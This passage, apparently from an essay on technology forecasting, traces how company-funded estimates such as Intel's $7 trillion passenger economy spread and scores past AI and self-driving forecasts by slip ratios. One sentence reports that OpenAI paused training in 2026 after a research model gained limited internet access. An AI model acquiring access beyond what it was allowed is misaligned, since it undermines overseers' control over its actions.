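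A filing is the best source for current facts, such as the share of Anthropic's code that AI writes. It is a poor source of dates, but its list of risks usually includes what could delay them. Tesla's warnings about self-driving helped it in court, and they would have helped a buyer in 2019 even more. A technical report gives definitions and measurements that an interview leaves out. An interview is often the only place where an executive names a date, which the forecaster can then check against the filing and the technical report.

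### When the company pays for the test

Incentives can also affect the evidence that other people use to forecast. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI created in 2024 to measure AI progress. The leading models scored under 2 percent at first. On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored a little over 25 percent, as Fortune (2025) reported, and many people began to expect advances in AI sooner.

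The same day, the public learned that OpenAI had paid for the test. A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that mathematicians who had written the problems did not know this. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still preparing. OpenAI would get those 50 problems but not their solutions.

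Epoch AI apologised. Fortune reports that a director said OpenAI's contract had prevented earlier disclosure. But Epoch AI itself says that although it needed OpenAI's permission to go public, nothing in the agreement stopped it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

None of this shows that the score was false. The Decoder quotes Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, who believed OpenAI had reported it accurately but could not vouch for it without an independent test. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and got about 10 percent, well under half the 25 percent announced in December. The gap doesn't prove cheating, because OpenAI had used more computing power in December and probably a different version of the model and of the problem set. Later models have scored far above 25 percent, so anyone who expected rapid progress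 after the announcement was right. But the announcement made it look as though a releasable model had reached that score sooner than one did.

Like OpenAI, Meta controlled the conditions of its own test. Sarma and colleagues describe how it entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick, substantially different from the one it released, in a popular public ranking where people vote for the better of two answers. They also cite research showing that outside testers often get substantially lower scores than developers report. A forecaster extending a trend in test scores should therefore use results from one independent tester throughout, because switching from a company's figures to an outsider's can create a false jump or slowdown.

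## How a story of inevitability spreads and when it makes itself true

Most people hear a company's forecast from journalists, consultants or officials, and may not realize it came from the company. In June 2017 the chip maker Intel (2017) announced that driverless vehicles would create a "passenger economy" worth $7 trillion a year by 2050. Within days the number appeared in Fortune, on car websites and in the insurance trade press. Every outlet was repeating one estimate that Intel had commissioned, but a reader who saw it in several places could have taken it for a common view.

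### One estimate in nine documents

The estimate came from *Accelerating the Future* (Lanctot, 2017), a report by the research firm Strategy Analytics. The report openly states that Intel had engaged the firm "to validate the hypothesis" that such an economy was coming and had "massive economic potential". Intel hoped to sell computing hardware for these cars and had reached its conclusion before the firm made its estimate.

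Strategy Analytics started from its own forecast that fully driverless (SAE Level 5) cars would begin spreading in 2035 and make up nearly half of all vehicles sold by 2050. It then estimated how many would work as taxis or delivery vans, how often people would use them, and how much those people would pay. Its three production scenarios were called standard, accelerated and delayed, so Level 5 cars arrive in all of them. Lanctot warned that forecasting decades ahead is "extremely challenging" and that the result described "one particular scenario". Intel left both warnings out of its press release.

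Copying errors show how the figures spread. Lanctot estimated that revenue from 2030 to 2035 could approach $800 billion in total, but Intel's release gave $800 billion for 2035 alone. IBTimes UK repeated Intel's version. *Survey*, an article on the car-sales site Cars.com, wrote "$800 billion a year", and Canadian Underwriter's *Intel predicts autonomous driving will spur new ‘passenger economy’ worth US$7 trillion* (2017) wrote $800 million. All three articles assigned the revenue to 2035 alone, so their writers probably worked from the release and not from the report. The Drive's *Here’s Why Intel Thinks Self-Driving Cars Will Be a $7 Trillion Business* gave the saving on accidents as $234 million instead of $234 billion. Morris (2017), in *Driverless Cars Will Be Part of a $7 Trillion Market by 2050*, credited the study to both Intel and Strategy Analytics, which can make one source look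 like two.

Lanctot also estimated that driverless vehicles would save 585,000 lives between 2035 and 2045, based on the assumption, given without evidence, that they would prevent 5 percent of road accidents. That same month, Dickman, who ran Intel's policy on automated driving, used the figure in *Intel Applauds U.S. House Hearing on Self-Driving Cars* to support bills before Congress. Dickman miscopied it as 535,000 and attributed the saving to the cars' "inherent safety." GSA, a semiconductor trade association, also republished the report, and its *The Economic Impact of the Emerging Passenger Economy* (2017) notes that Intel is an executive member.

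The nine documents, counting the report and the release, have one origin. All the news outlets named Intel, so a careful reader could have traced the claim in a few minutes. Nine sources that share all of their error have a correlation of 1, so they count as one in the formula for the effective number of independent experts.

### How an industry's figures became official

In Britain, similar figures appeared in official forecasts. In February 2015 the carmakers' trade body, SMMT, asked Parliament for a government research fund for connected and autonomous vehicles. Its *Written evidence* added that SMMT was studying the vehicles' economic impact. The next month the government announced a £200 million fund. SMMT's study, KPMG's *Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2015), put the benefits at £51 billion a year by 2030 and cited the new fund, which the industry had asked for, as a reason to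 expect Britain to lead.

The government then paid for forecasts of its own. Transport Systems Catapult's *Market Forecast for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) valued the British market at £28 billion in 2035. The 2020 edition, Connected Places Catapult's *Market Summary for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, raised this to £41.7 billion even though it forecast fewer vehicle sales, because it also expected the technology to stay more expensive, which more than offset the lower sales. A reader who saw only the two totals would have wrongly thought the outlook had improved.

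The 2020 forecasters used an estimate from Intel, a company with chips to sell, as an outside check on the government forecast's figures for the technology alone. Intel's estimate was $70 billion, or about £57 billion, by 2030, and the forecasters took it from a BBC news story they had consulted in March 2017. It was nearly three times their central figure of £19.5 billion, but they noted that it fell between their central and high cases and called it "well positioned".

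techUK, a technology trade body, then cited the official £41.7 billion figure back to Parliament, correctly attributing it to Connected Places Catapult. By 2025, Highways Magazine's *DfT announces AI transport action plan* was reporting that Britain's self-driving law would "add £42bn to the UK economy". But the £41.7 billion is what buyers would pay for the vehicles, most of which would replace ordinary cars. Connected Places Catapult put the value added at £6.3 billion from making vehicles and £2.7 billion from making the technology. Only the £2.7 billion would be mostly new, so the magazine's figure is about 15 times too large.

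The government also set a date. CSIC, a Cambridge engineering centre, quotes it as wanting, in November 2017, fully self-driving cars "without a human operator, on UK roads by 2021". According to Hansard (2017), the official record of Parliament, Baroness Young told the House of Lords the next month that the government's approach seemed "a statement of faith". She asked whether the target meant that everyone would be in such cars by 2021 or that there would be "the odd" one. In forecasting terms, she was asking for resolution criteria. Young had sat on the committee that investigated the subject, and she said its witnesses were "mustard-keen" but admitted under questioning that the benefits were largely theoretical. She singled out the man from the RAC Foundation, a motoring research charity, as realistic about the pace.

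The law on automated vehicles takes full effect only in 2027. By 2023 a committee of MPs had concluded that progress "has failed to meet many of its promoters' predictions", according to Auto Express' *Self-driving car tech could add to congestion and bring new dangers*. The government kept its target despite these doubts. Lobby groups still commission forecasts. Moran (2026), in *Autonomous vehicle deployment could boost UK economy, says US trade group*, reports one of £4.5 billion by 2050. That figure covers only automated ride-hailing, so it cannot be compared with KPMG's £51 billion.

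### When promises become requirements

The sociologist Harro van Lente described how such promises gain force in his 1993 doctoral thesis on promising technologies. Engineers or companies promise that something will be possible. If enough people accept the promise, funders write it into their programmes and firms write it into their plans. After that, anyone who doesn't work towards it seems to be falling behind, so an option becomes a requirement. The carmakers' trade body made this argument in its introduction to KPMG's study, which warned that Britain "must not let this opportunity pass us by".

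Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and van Lente reviewed this research in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006). They call expectations "performative" because they help create the future they describe, by attracting money, coordinating people who have never met and justifying decisions. They also discuss evidence that the people closest to the work are often less certain than those one step removed. Self-driving cars fit that pattern, since Chris Urmson at Google was far more cautious than John Zimmer at Lyft.

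Moore's law is the standard example of a prediction that made itself come true. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year and predicted that this would continue for ten more years. In 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years. Decades later he called the law more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because every chip maker knew that a company that fell behind this pace would lose to the others. From the early 1990s the industry published shared roadmaps of what each generation of chips would need and when. Equipment makers could then spend years developing a machine for printing circuits, confident that customers would be ready for it.

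Keeping up with Moore's law became very expensive. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that each doubling of chip density had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The forecast kept coming true for as long as the companies that believed it could pay for the work, but progress slowed in the 2010s, and the industry published its last roadmap of this kind in 2016.

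Self-driving companies also had the belief and the money, but they lacked several things that chip makers had. Sales of each generation of chips paid for developing the next, while a robotaxi saves nothing on drivers until it can work without one. Chip engineers knew their next step was to make the same parts smaller, but self-driving engineers could not list the rare situations their cars still had to learn to handle. Chip makers also shared a timetable with their suppliers, whereas self-driving companies mostly worked on the same problem separately and in secret.

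Most importantly, chip makers and their suppliers controlled nearly everything that the prophecy depended on. Driverless cars also have to cope with pedestrians, tow trucks and regulators, which their makers don't control. Lanctot wrote that the passenger economy would arrive only when consumers "embrace as fact that these vehicles are 100 percent safe", and an industry's own belief in the technology can't make consumers accept that.

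AI models resemble chips more than self-driving cars in most of these respects. Companies can measure how performance improves with computing power, they sell each generation, and their suppliers plan years ahead around shared expectations. Belief that progress is inevitable should therefore speed up AI capability more than it sped up self-driving. It should speed up adoption in hospitals or courts much less, because that depends on people outside the industry.

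### Why some stories spread

The economist Robert Shiller, in *Narrative Economics* (2019), compares economic stories to epidemics. In the simplest epidemic model, the outcome depends on R, the number of new people each carrier would tell before losing interest if nobody had heard the story yet. The share of people who eventually hear it, z, satisfies:

z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

About 18 percent of people hear the story if R is 1.1, about 58 percent if R is 1.5, and about 80 percent if R is 2. A story that is slightly easier to repeat therefore reaches far more people, and whether it is true affects its reach only if that changes how often people repeat it. A round number such as $7 trillion, in a press release with a ready-made graphic, is easy to repeat.

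Shiller's evidence is mostly counts of how often phrases appeared in newspapers and books. The counts often rise and fall as an epidemic does, but they rarely show whether a story moved the economy or spread because of it. The epidemic model explains why popularity is weak evidence for a forecast, but it cannot predict which stories will come true.

The consultancy Gartner has published a more specific pattern, the hype cycle, since 1995. In it, expectations climb to a peak, collapse into a "trough of disillusionment" and then recover as the technology becomes productive. The curve comforts people whose technology has disappointed, because it implies that success comes next.

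Few technologies follow the hype cycle. The Economist checked breakthrough technologies in 2024 and found that perhaps a fifth went from excitement through disappointment to wide use. About six in ten of those that fell into the trough of disappointment never came out. The investor Michael Mullany reviewed two decades of Gartner's charts in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016) and found more than 50 technologies that appeared for only one year. In 2013 van Lente and two colleagues compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, and found that the pattern of hype differed among them. Saying that AI is at its peak, as Coyne does, or that it will recover after a slump, therefore gives a forecaster very little information about dates.

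### Whether anyone can stop it

In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff uses the word "inevitabilism" for the doctrine that computing must spread into every part of life. She argues that companies collect personal data because it is profitable, and that calling this collection inevitable hides their choices and makes resistance seem pointless.

In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna call "AI" a marketing term for several unrelated kinds of automation. They argue that people who promise a machine paradise and people who warn of human extinction caused by machines both assume that immensely powerful machines are coming. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, argues in *Artificial Power* (2025) that AI's current path serves a few very large companies and that the public should decide whether and where to use the technology.

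These critics are right that the outcome depends on people's choices, but a forecaster still has to predict those choices. Bender and Hanna also think the systems are much weaker than their makers claim. That view has held up poorly, as AI has since solved long-standing problems in mathematics.

The best reply to the critics relies on competition, not on a myth of inevitability. Suppose two companies would both rather pause together than race. If each still does better by racing, whatever the other does, both will race. States face the same problem, and no court can hold them to an agreement. On this view, AI is very hard to stop because any company or state that stops alone does worse.

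Two events in 2026 tested that argument. In June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) dates the order to 12 June and the models' return to 1 July. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

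Both events count against the claim that nobody can stop AI. OpenAI paused alone in the middle of a race, and the US government held back a leading American company despite its rivalry with China. But the pauses lasted only 11 and 19 days, and competitors could carry on. Even if each pause had delayed a one-year forecast by its full length, the slip ratios would have been only about 1.03 and 1.05. So far, the evidence fits the argument that competition will keep pauses short, but not the claim that it makes them impossible.

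Some stops last longer. Congress permanently ended the American supersonic airliner project while Britain and France were building their own. A forecaster should therefore give a long stop a probability above zero, and a higher probability for a stop in deployment than for one in capability, because a government can order a product withdrawn more easily than it can halt research everywhere.

### Doubt spreads in the same way

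People can also adopt a sceptical story without checking it. Todd reports that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's recent progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a critic of AI hype, called the forecast "pure fantasy". By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems.

Even this story needs to be traced to its original sources. Todd paraphrases Schmidt without quoting him, and his link for Marcus's phrase leads to a third person's post on X. Schmidt was clearly right about the direction, but scoring his forecast properly requires his original sentence, with the date and level of ability he named. Marcus's dismissal is easier to judge, because he ruled the event out by calling it a "fantasy".

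A popular statistic from August 2025 had a history similar to Intel's. News outlets reported that 95 percent of companies' AI pilots fail, and investors worried about it for weeks. The figure came from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by a group at MIT that develops systems for AI agents. It found that 60 percent of organisations had evaluated a specialised business tool, 20 percent had piloted one and 5 percent had put one into use. So about a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded, and the 95 percent includes organisations that never ran one.

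Many articles saying that AI slows programmers down traced back to METR's early 2025 trial. The trial was careful, but further articles about it added no evidence.

### How to test for capture

Readers can check whether a forecast reflects narrative capture by tracing each source back to where its number began and counting the origins. For the passenger economy, nine documents trace back to one origin. The British figures have more, because KPMG interviewed carmakers and used estimates from the research firm IHS, and the 2020 forecast also relied on Goldman Sachs. But most of these origins were companies planning to sell the vehicles or analysts who follow those companies, so their errors were probably related. Shared mistakes, like the $800 billion for 2035, suggest that one writer copied another.

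Counting a claim's independent origins shows how much weight its repetition should add. The many reports that Claude writes more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code all go back to one company filing, so the repetition adds no weight, though the filing is still fairly strong evidence.

It also helps to ask what evidence would have changed the story. Hardly any would have changed Intel's estimate, because even the delayed scenario had Level 5 cars on the road. The same question applies to someone who calls a forecast "pure fantasy". A good answer includes a measurement and a date. For example, a believer in rapid robotaxi growth might say that the forecast should move to a later date if Waymo's cars in California still need remote help as often at the end of 2027 as they do now.

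## How forecasts about AI have turned out

People who distrust AI forecasts can point to failures from the field's first decade. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work a man can do". Machines still can't do all of it, especially the physical work, so the slip ratio has passed 3. Two of Simon's narrower forecasts came true, but late. In 1957 he and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, in 1996, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, so each forecast took about four times as long as predicted to come true.

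In a study for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) examined old AI forecasts and the common view that AI is always overhyped. He found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later accounts often exaggerate it. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks, not human-level AI.

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years away, perhaps because that is close enough to sound important but too distant to embarrass the forecaster soon. Sceptics still quote the paper's claim that experts' dates looked much like everyone else's, although the research group AI Impacts traced it to a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

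Later surveys show a similar pattern. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported that the median expert gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving around 2040 to 2050. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median was 2047, 24 years ahead. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives newer figures from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. That spring, the median expert expected most of the panel to agree by 2050 that AGI existed, if that happened this century. This was again 24 years ahead. The experts gave it only an 80 percent chance of happening this century, so the date by which they thought AGI more likely than not was closer to 2057.

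These dates are also less exact than they look. Sarma and colleagues note that rewording a question about the same kind of AI can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that researchers fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgment. None of the dates has passed, so they provide little evidence of forecasters' accuracy, and shorter-term forecasts provide more.

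### Hinton and the radiologists

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them at reading scans within five years, though he added that it might take ten. His forecast and his advice should be scored separately.

Whether Hinton's forecast about reading scans has come true depends on which scans count. In January 2020, Google researchers reported in Nature that their system had read breast X-rays more accurately than six radiologists. If that counts, the forecast came true in a little over three years, for a slip ratio of about 0.6. But Hinton had not limited it to one kind of scan. In May 2025 he told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. If the forecast covers scans in general, it had still not come true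 by then, so its slip ratio is at least 1.7.

The advice about training was wrong. The same newspaper reported that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016. Besides reading scans, radiologists advise other doctors, perform procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis. AI brought a large gain in a Swedish trial with more than 80,000 women, published in 2023, but it assisted radiologists rather than replacing them. Radiologists working with AI found about 20 percent more breast cancers and did 44 percent less screen reading than those working without it.

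### Forecasters who expected too little

Since 2022, most errors in AI forecasts have been underestimates of progress. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 169 superforecasters and experts in AI, climate and other fields answered 172 questions, 38 of which have since resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group gave to the AI outcomes that occurred.

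| AI outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The olympiad result came in July 2025. The median superforecaster had expected it in 2035 and the median expert in 2030, so the slip ratios are about 0.2 and 0.4.

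If the four questions were unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four outcomes. But better language models raise all four scores together, so the forecasts were closer to one bad miss than to four. Even so, giving a 2.3 percent chance to something that then happened is a large error.

The same superforecasters expected too much of climate technology. Their median forecast for hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the total was 0.01 million. The experts were further off on both, at $3.50 and 0.60 million tonnes. They expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better AI scores may therefore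 owe as much to general optimism about technology as to knowledge of AI.

Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Individually, neither did better than assuming that nothing changes or extending the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but not clearly better than extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits these simple rules. Still, anyone who forecasts AI by judgment should first check what the trend implies.

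The forecasters may have been wrong about AI because they expected its inputs to grow slowly. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares their estimates with those of Epoch AI. Superforecasters expected spending on the largest training runs, the computations that produce a new model, to grow by 6 to 11 percent a year, while Epoch AI's range was 34 to 91 percent. They expected better algorithms to multiply the value of computing power by 1.2 to 1.6 a year, while Epoch AI's range was 1.6 to 4.5. Together, these two inputs would multiply effective computing power over three years by 2 to 5 on the superforecasters' figures and by 10 to about 600 on Epoch AI's. Sarma and colleagues estimate that computing power for leading models has multiplied by four to six each year since 2010, so the superforecasters were in effect predicting that a long trend would break.

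### Scoring the forecasts of 2024 to 2026

The biggest miss is in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey that asked when AI would solve an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. This took less than two years instead of the forecast 30 or so, for a slip ratio of 0.06, the lowest in any of these comparisons.

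People who followed AI closely did little better on this question. In 2025 LEAP's median expert gave AI a 10 percent chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2027. Todd's estimate was 7 percent by December 2027, although he had been more bullish than most on other mathematics questions. He says he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

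Todd's review, published in October 2026, covers several other forecasts:

- In August 2025 Todd expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It scored 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026.
- Todd expected 23 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, which was well above the average forecast. AI scored 53 percent a year early.
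- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. It was $100 billion by July.
- Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7 percent.

Todd blames his errors partly on how he read the trends. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast a rate halfway between the old pace and the new one, but the new pace continued. He also assumed test scores rise in a straight line. A rise from 2 to 4 percent roughly doubles the odds of a right answer, as does a rise from 10 to 20, so a forecaster who sees a two-point gain and expects another two points will guess far too low.

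Forecasts of METR's time horizon show experts still making the same mistake of underestimating AI progress. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long human experts take, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate, such as 80 percent. When LEAP surveyed its panel in April and May 2026, the best 80 percent horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but on 8 May METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

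The same experts gave an even chance that AI would reach an 80 percent horizon of eight hours by 2030. Sarma and colleagues report that METR's 50 percent horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. If the 80 percent horizon doubled at that rate, it would grow from 1.5 to eight hours in about 17 months, by September 2027. If it took until the end of 2030, it would be doubling only about every two years. The experts may have had reasons to expect a slowdown, but the Mythos result suggests that it had not begun.

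LEAP's members have since come to expect faster progress. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters raised their average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 from 7.50 to 7.89 on a ten-point scale, and experts raised theirs from 7.86 to 8.06. AI researchers' median dates had also moved earlier between 2022 and 2023. These forecasters probably haven't revised enough, like the robotaxi executives who moved their dates later twice.

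Enthusiasts were more accurate than experts in general. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people who forecast five test scores for the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Test | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
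| Cybench (security competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of these forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly because many people answered after OpenAI announced o3's high score in December 2024. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that the median forecast made before that announcement was already out of date by the end of 2024. That assessment uses OpenAI's own figure, which Epoch AI's later test of o3 didn't match.

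Even these enthusiasts greatly underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Musk's AI company, to reach a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2025, but the three reached $30.4 billion. The survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure, which explains only part of the error. Many also assumed revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew nearly fivefold.

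Forecasters with the most aggressive timelines tended to predict progress too early. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI automating its own development during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, later raised the estimate to about 75 percent. Todd puts it at 70 to 90 percent. A pace of 75 percent gives a slip ratio of 1 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.3, and Todd's range gives 1.1 to 1.4.

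AI 2027 overestimated progress on a coding benchmark and underestimated revenue. It forecast a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5. It forecast that the leading company would reach $18 billion in annualised revenue by the end of that year, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. For September 2026 it forecast $38 billion, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. The scenario described the course of events that Kokotajlo and his co-writers thought most likely, in which milestones came earlier than in their median forecasts. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding was 2029, and his co-writer Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

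Company leaders were also somewhat early, since by Todd's reckoning their "six months" meant six to 18.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1965 | Machines can do any human work by 1985 | Not reached | Open, at least 3 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Computer is chess champion by 1967 | 1997 | About 4 |
| Hinton, 2016 | AI reads scans better than radiologists by 2021 | 2020, for breast screening | 0.6; at least 1.7 for all scans |
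| Superforecasters, 2022 | Olympiad gold in 2035 | 2025 | 0.2 |
| AI experts, 2022 | Olympiad gold in 2030 | 2025 | 0.4 |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Problem like a Millennium one solved in 2054 | 2026 | 0.06 |
| Todd, 2025 | 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | Passed by the end of 2025 | At most 0.3 |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Pace of progress | 70 to 90 percent of forecast | 1.1 to 1.4 |
| AI company leaders | "Six months" | Six to 18 months | 1 to 3 |

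Specific predictions for a single year remain hard for anyone to get right. The State of AI Report had counted 53 percent of its first 59 forecasts as hits, and it now counts 48 percent of 69. If the earlier grades have not changed, only two of the newest ten were full hits.

### Capability and adoption

Forecasters mostly underestimated what AI could do, but Todd and most of the forecasters he reviewed correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. AI revenue beat every forecast but is still small relative to the world economy. World output is more than $110 trillion a year, so $100 billion of AI revenue is less than 0.1 percent of it. A business of that size can grow fivefold in a year without showing up in national statistics.

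Forecasts have often predicted wide use of AI too early. Sam Altman forecast that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, would join the workforce in 2025, and the AI Forecast Ledger marks this forecast as missed. *AI 2027* predicted that personal-assistant agents would struggle to find many users in mid-2025, which Lifland and Kokotajlo judge correct. Epoch AI's forecasters expected 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6 percent did.

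Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving team until 2022, complained in an October 2025 interview about "over-prediction" in the industry and said he thought this would be the decade of agents, not the year. Understanding AI, a newsletter that reported the interview, compares AI with the personal computer. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the American productivity boom came only in 1997. The newsletter also reports that, in the MIT study behind the 95 percent failure figure, pilots that used general models such as ChatGPT led to successful use 40 percent of the time.

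Robots have lagged behind software. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. The median forecast for writing a high-school essay was 2026, but ChatGPT was writing school essays in 2022. The median forecast for a robot folding laundry as well as a shop worker was about 2022, but nobody had solved laundry folding by 2023, according to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*. The article calls the researchers' forecasts "just right" overall, but an average can look accurate when essays come four years early and laundry folding comes late.

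The split between robots and software is not perfect. The researchers had expected AI to master the video game Angry Birds by about 2019, and it had not by 2023. But the split matches the climate forecasts in the 2022 tournament and Kott and Perconti's finding that forecasts about information technologies were more accurate than forecasts about physical ones.

### Why AI and self-driving cars turned out differently

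Part of the contrast comes from comparing different forecasters. Most of the self-driving forecasts scored earlier came from companies promoting their own cars, and their median slip ratio was at least 2. AI company leaders had similar ratios, from 1 to 3. The AI forecasts that proved too late came from academics, superforecasters and the public. Some outsiders were too optimistic about cars, such as Business Insider with its forecast of 10 million by 2020, but the cautious ones did well. In the 2016 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to drive trucks by 2027, while Ford and Lyft promised that same year to have driverless fleets by 2021. McKinsey's executives now say 2032 for trucks.

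Company leaders' forecasts were too early in both fields, but cautious outsiders were about right on cars and expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. People usually offer four explanations for this difference.

The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year, and performance has improved fairly regularly with it. Forecasters who underestimated this growth underestimated AI. Self-driving cars benefited less, because a car can't use more computing power than it can carry, and more of it doesn't supply the rare situations that engineers failed to anticipate. But computing power doesn't fully explain the difference. Laundry-folding robots could draw on the same growth and still arrived later than forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo also estimated in early 2026, with great uncertainty, that no company had yet done a training run substantially larger than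 the one for GPT-4.5, released a year before. AI kept improving anyway, because companies used computing power in other ways, such as giving models more practice on problems and more time to think about each answer.

**Tolerance for errors.** A programmer can use code that is right four times out of five, because tests catch many of the mistakes. A car has to be right nearly always. METR's figures show how much reliability costs. In late 2025 it estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks of nearly five hours with 50 percent success, but tasks of only about 27 minutes with 80 percent success. METR fits a curve in which the odds of failure rise as a power of the task's length:

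failure ÷ success = (task length ÷ 50 percent horizon)^b

At 80 percent success the left side is 0.25, and 27 minutes is about 0.093 of the 50 percent horizon, so b is about 0.58. At 99 percent success the left side is 1 ÷ 99, which gives a task length of about seven seconds. That figure is only an illustration, because it is far outside the data METR used. The 80 percent horizon has also since passed three hours. Still, the drop in task length at higher success rates does explain how the same system can impress people who check its work and be useless to people who can't.

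AI did better in mathematics than anywhere else, even though mathematics tolerates no errors. It helped that a computer can check a proof and discard it if it is wrong, whereas a driving mistake can't be undone. Tolerance for errors explains adoption better than capability does. In radiology, for example, software read breast scans well in 2020, yet hospitals kept radiologists to take responsibility for the results.

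In most of the cases, progress came early where systems could run many quick trials with a reliable check on the results. AI systems can attempt a mathematics problem or a programming task millions of times and learn from an automatic check on the answer, and progress in both fields came early. Karpathy calls this training method "terrible" because it grades a long chain of reasoning only by its result, but he adds that everything before it was worse. Laundry, carbon capture and driving need trials in the physical world, and they came late. Self-driving companies could run many trials in simulators, but these included only the situations their engineers had thought of, and the cars had trouble with the others. Angry Birds is an exception, since it came late even though a computer can play it any number of times.

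Physical risk is the weakest explanation on its own. Forecasts about folding shirts and the price of hydrogen were both too early, though neither a badly folded shirt nor expensive hydrogen injures anyone. Risk matters more once a system works, because it gives regulators a reason to restrict the system, as California did with Waymo on its freeways.

These explanations come from a few already known cases, so a good fit proves little. But a forecaster can check in advance whether trials in a field are cheap and their results can be reliably checked. On that basis, an AI forecast about programming, chip design or mathematics needs less correction than one about nursing, construction or courtroom work.

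### Objections to the record

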